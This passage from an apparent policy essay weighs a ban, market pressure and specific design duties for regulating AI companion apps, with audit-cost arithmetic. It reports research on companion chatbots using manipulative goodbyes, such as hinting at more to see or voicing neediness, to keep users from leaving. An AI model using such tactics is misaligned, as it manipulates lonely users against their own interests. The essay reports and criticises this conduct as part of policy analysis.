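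A ban would also be hardest on people with few alternatives. Song wasn't strongly attached to AI, but she had relied on it when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her age. People with money and technical skill could run a model on their own computers, while someone who depends on a free app would lose it.

Leaving adults to the market avoids this, and users do punish some bad behavior. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit and to criticize the app. But users have to recognize the tactic to punish it, and hints that there was more to see provoked less resentment than open neediness. People attached to a companion also can't switch as easily as phone customers can, because a competitor can't sell them the same companion. Users have little reason to like this approach, because it lets companies change or withdraw their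 companions without warning. Users who pay more also get better treatment. Ayrin paid $200 a month so that Leo would remember her for longer, while a company that earns nothing from a free user has more reason to press them to stay, subscribe or hand over data.

Duties on design fit the evidence best, as long as they are specific. A company can tell whether it asked users before training on their confessions, whether it gave them a month to save their conversations, and whether its chatbot lets them leave. A rule against pleasing someone "excessively" is harder to check, and a cautious company may respond to it by closing the service. Specific duties also have more public support than a ban. Voters wanted AI companies to act in users' best interests, and people who love their companions would benefit from most of the same rules.

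Complying with these duties costs money, which could make companion apps harder for poorer users to afford. If an independent audit cost $500,000 a year, a company with a million subscribers would need 50 cents a year from each to cover it, but one with 10,000 would need $50. Lawmakers could require audits only of large services and apply cheaper duties, such as letting people leave, to all services. Those duties should cover free accounts as fully as paid ones. Otherwise companies could charge extra for a companion that respects a user's goodbye.
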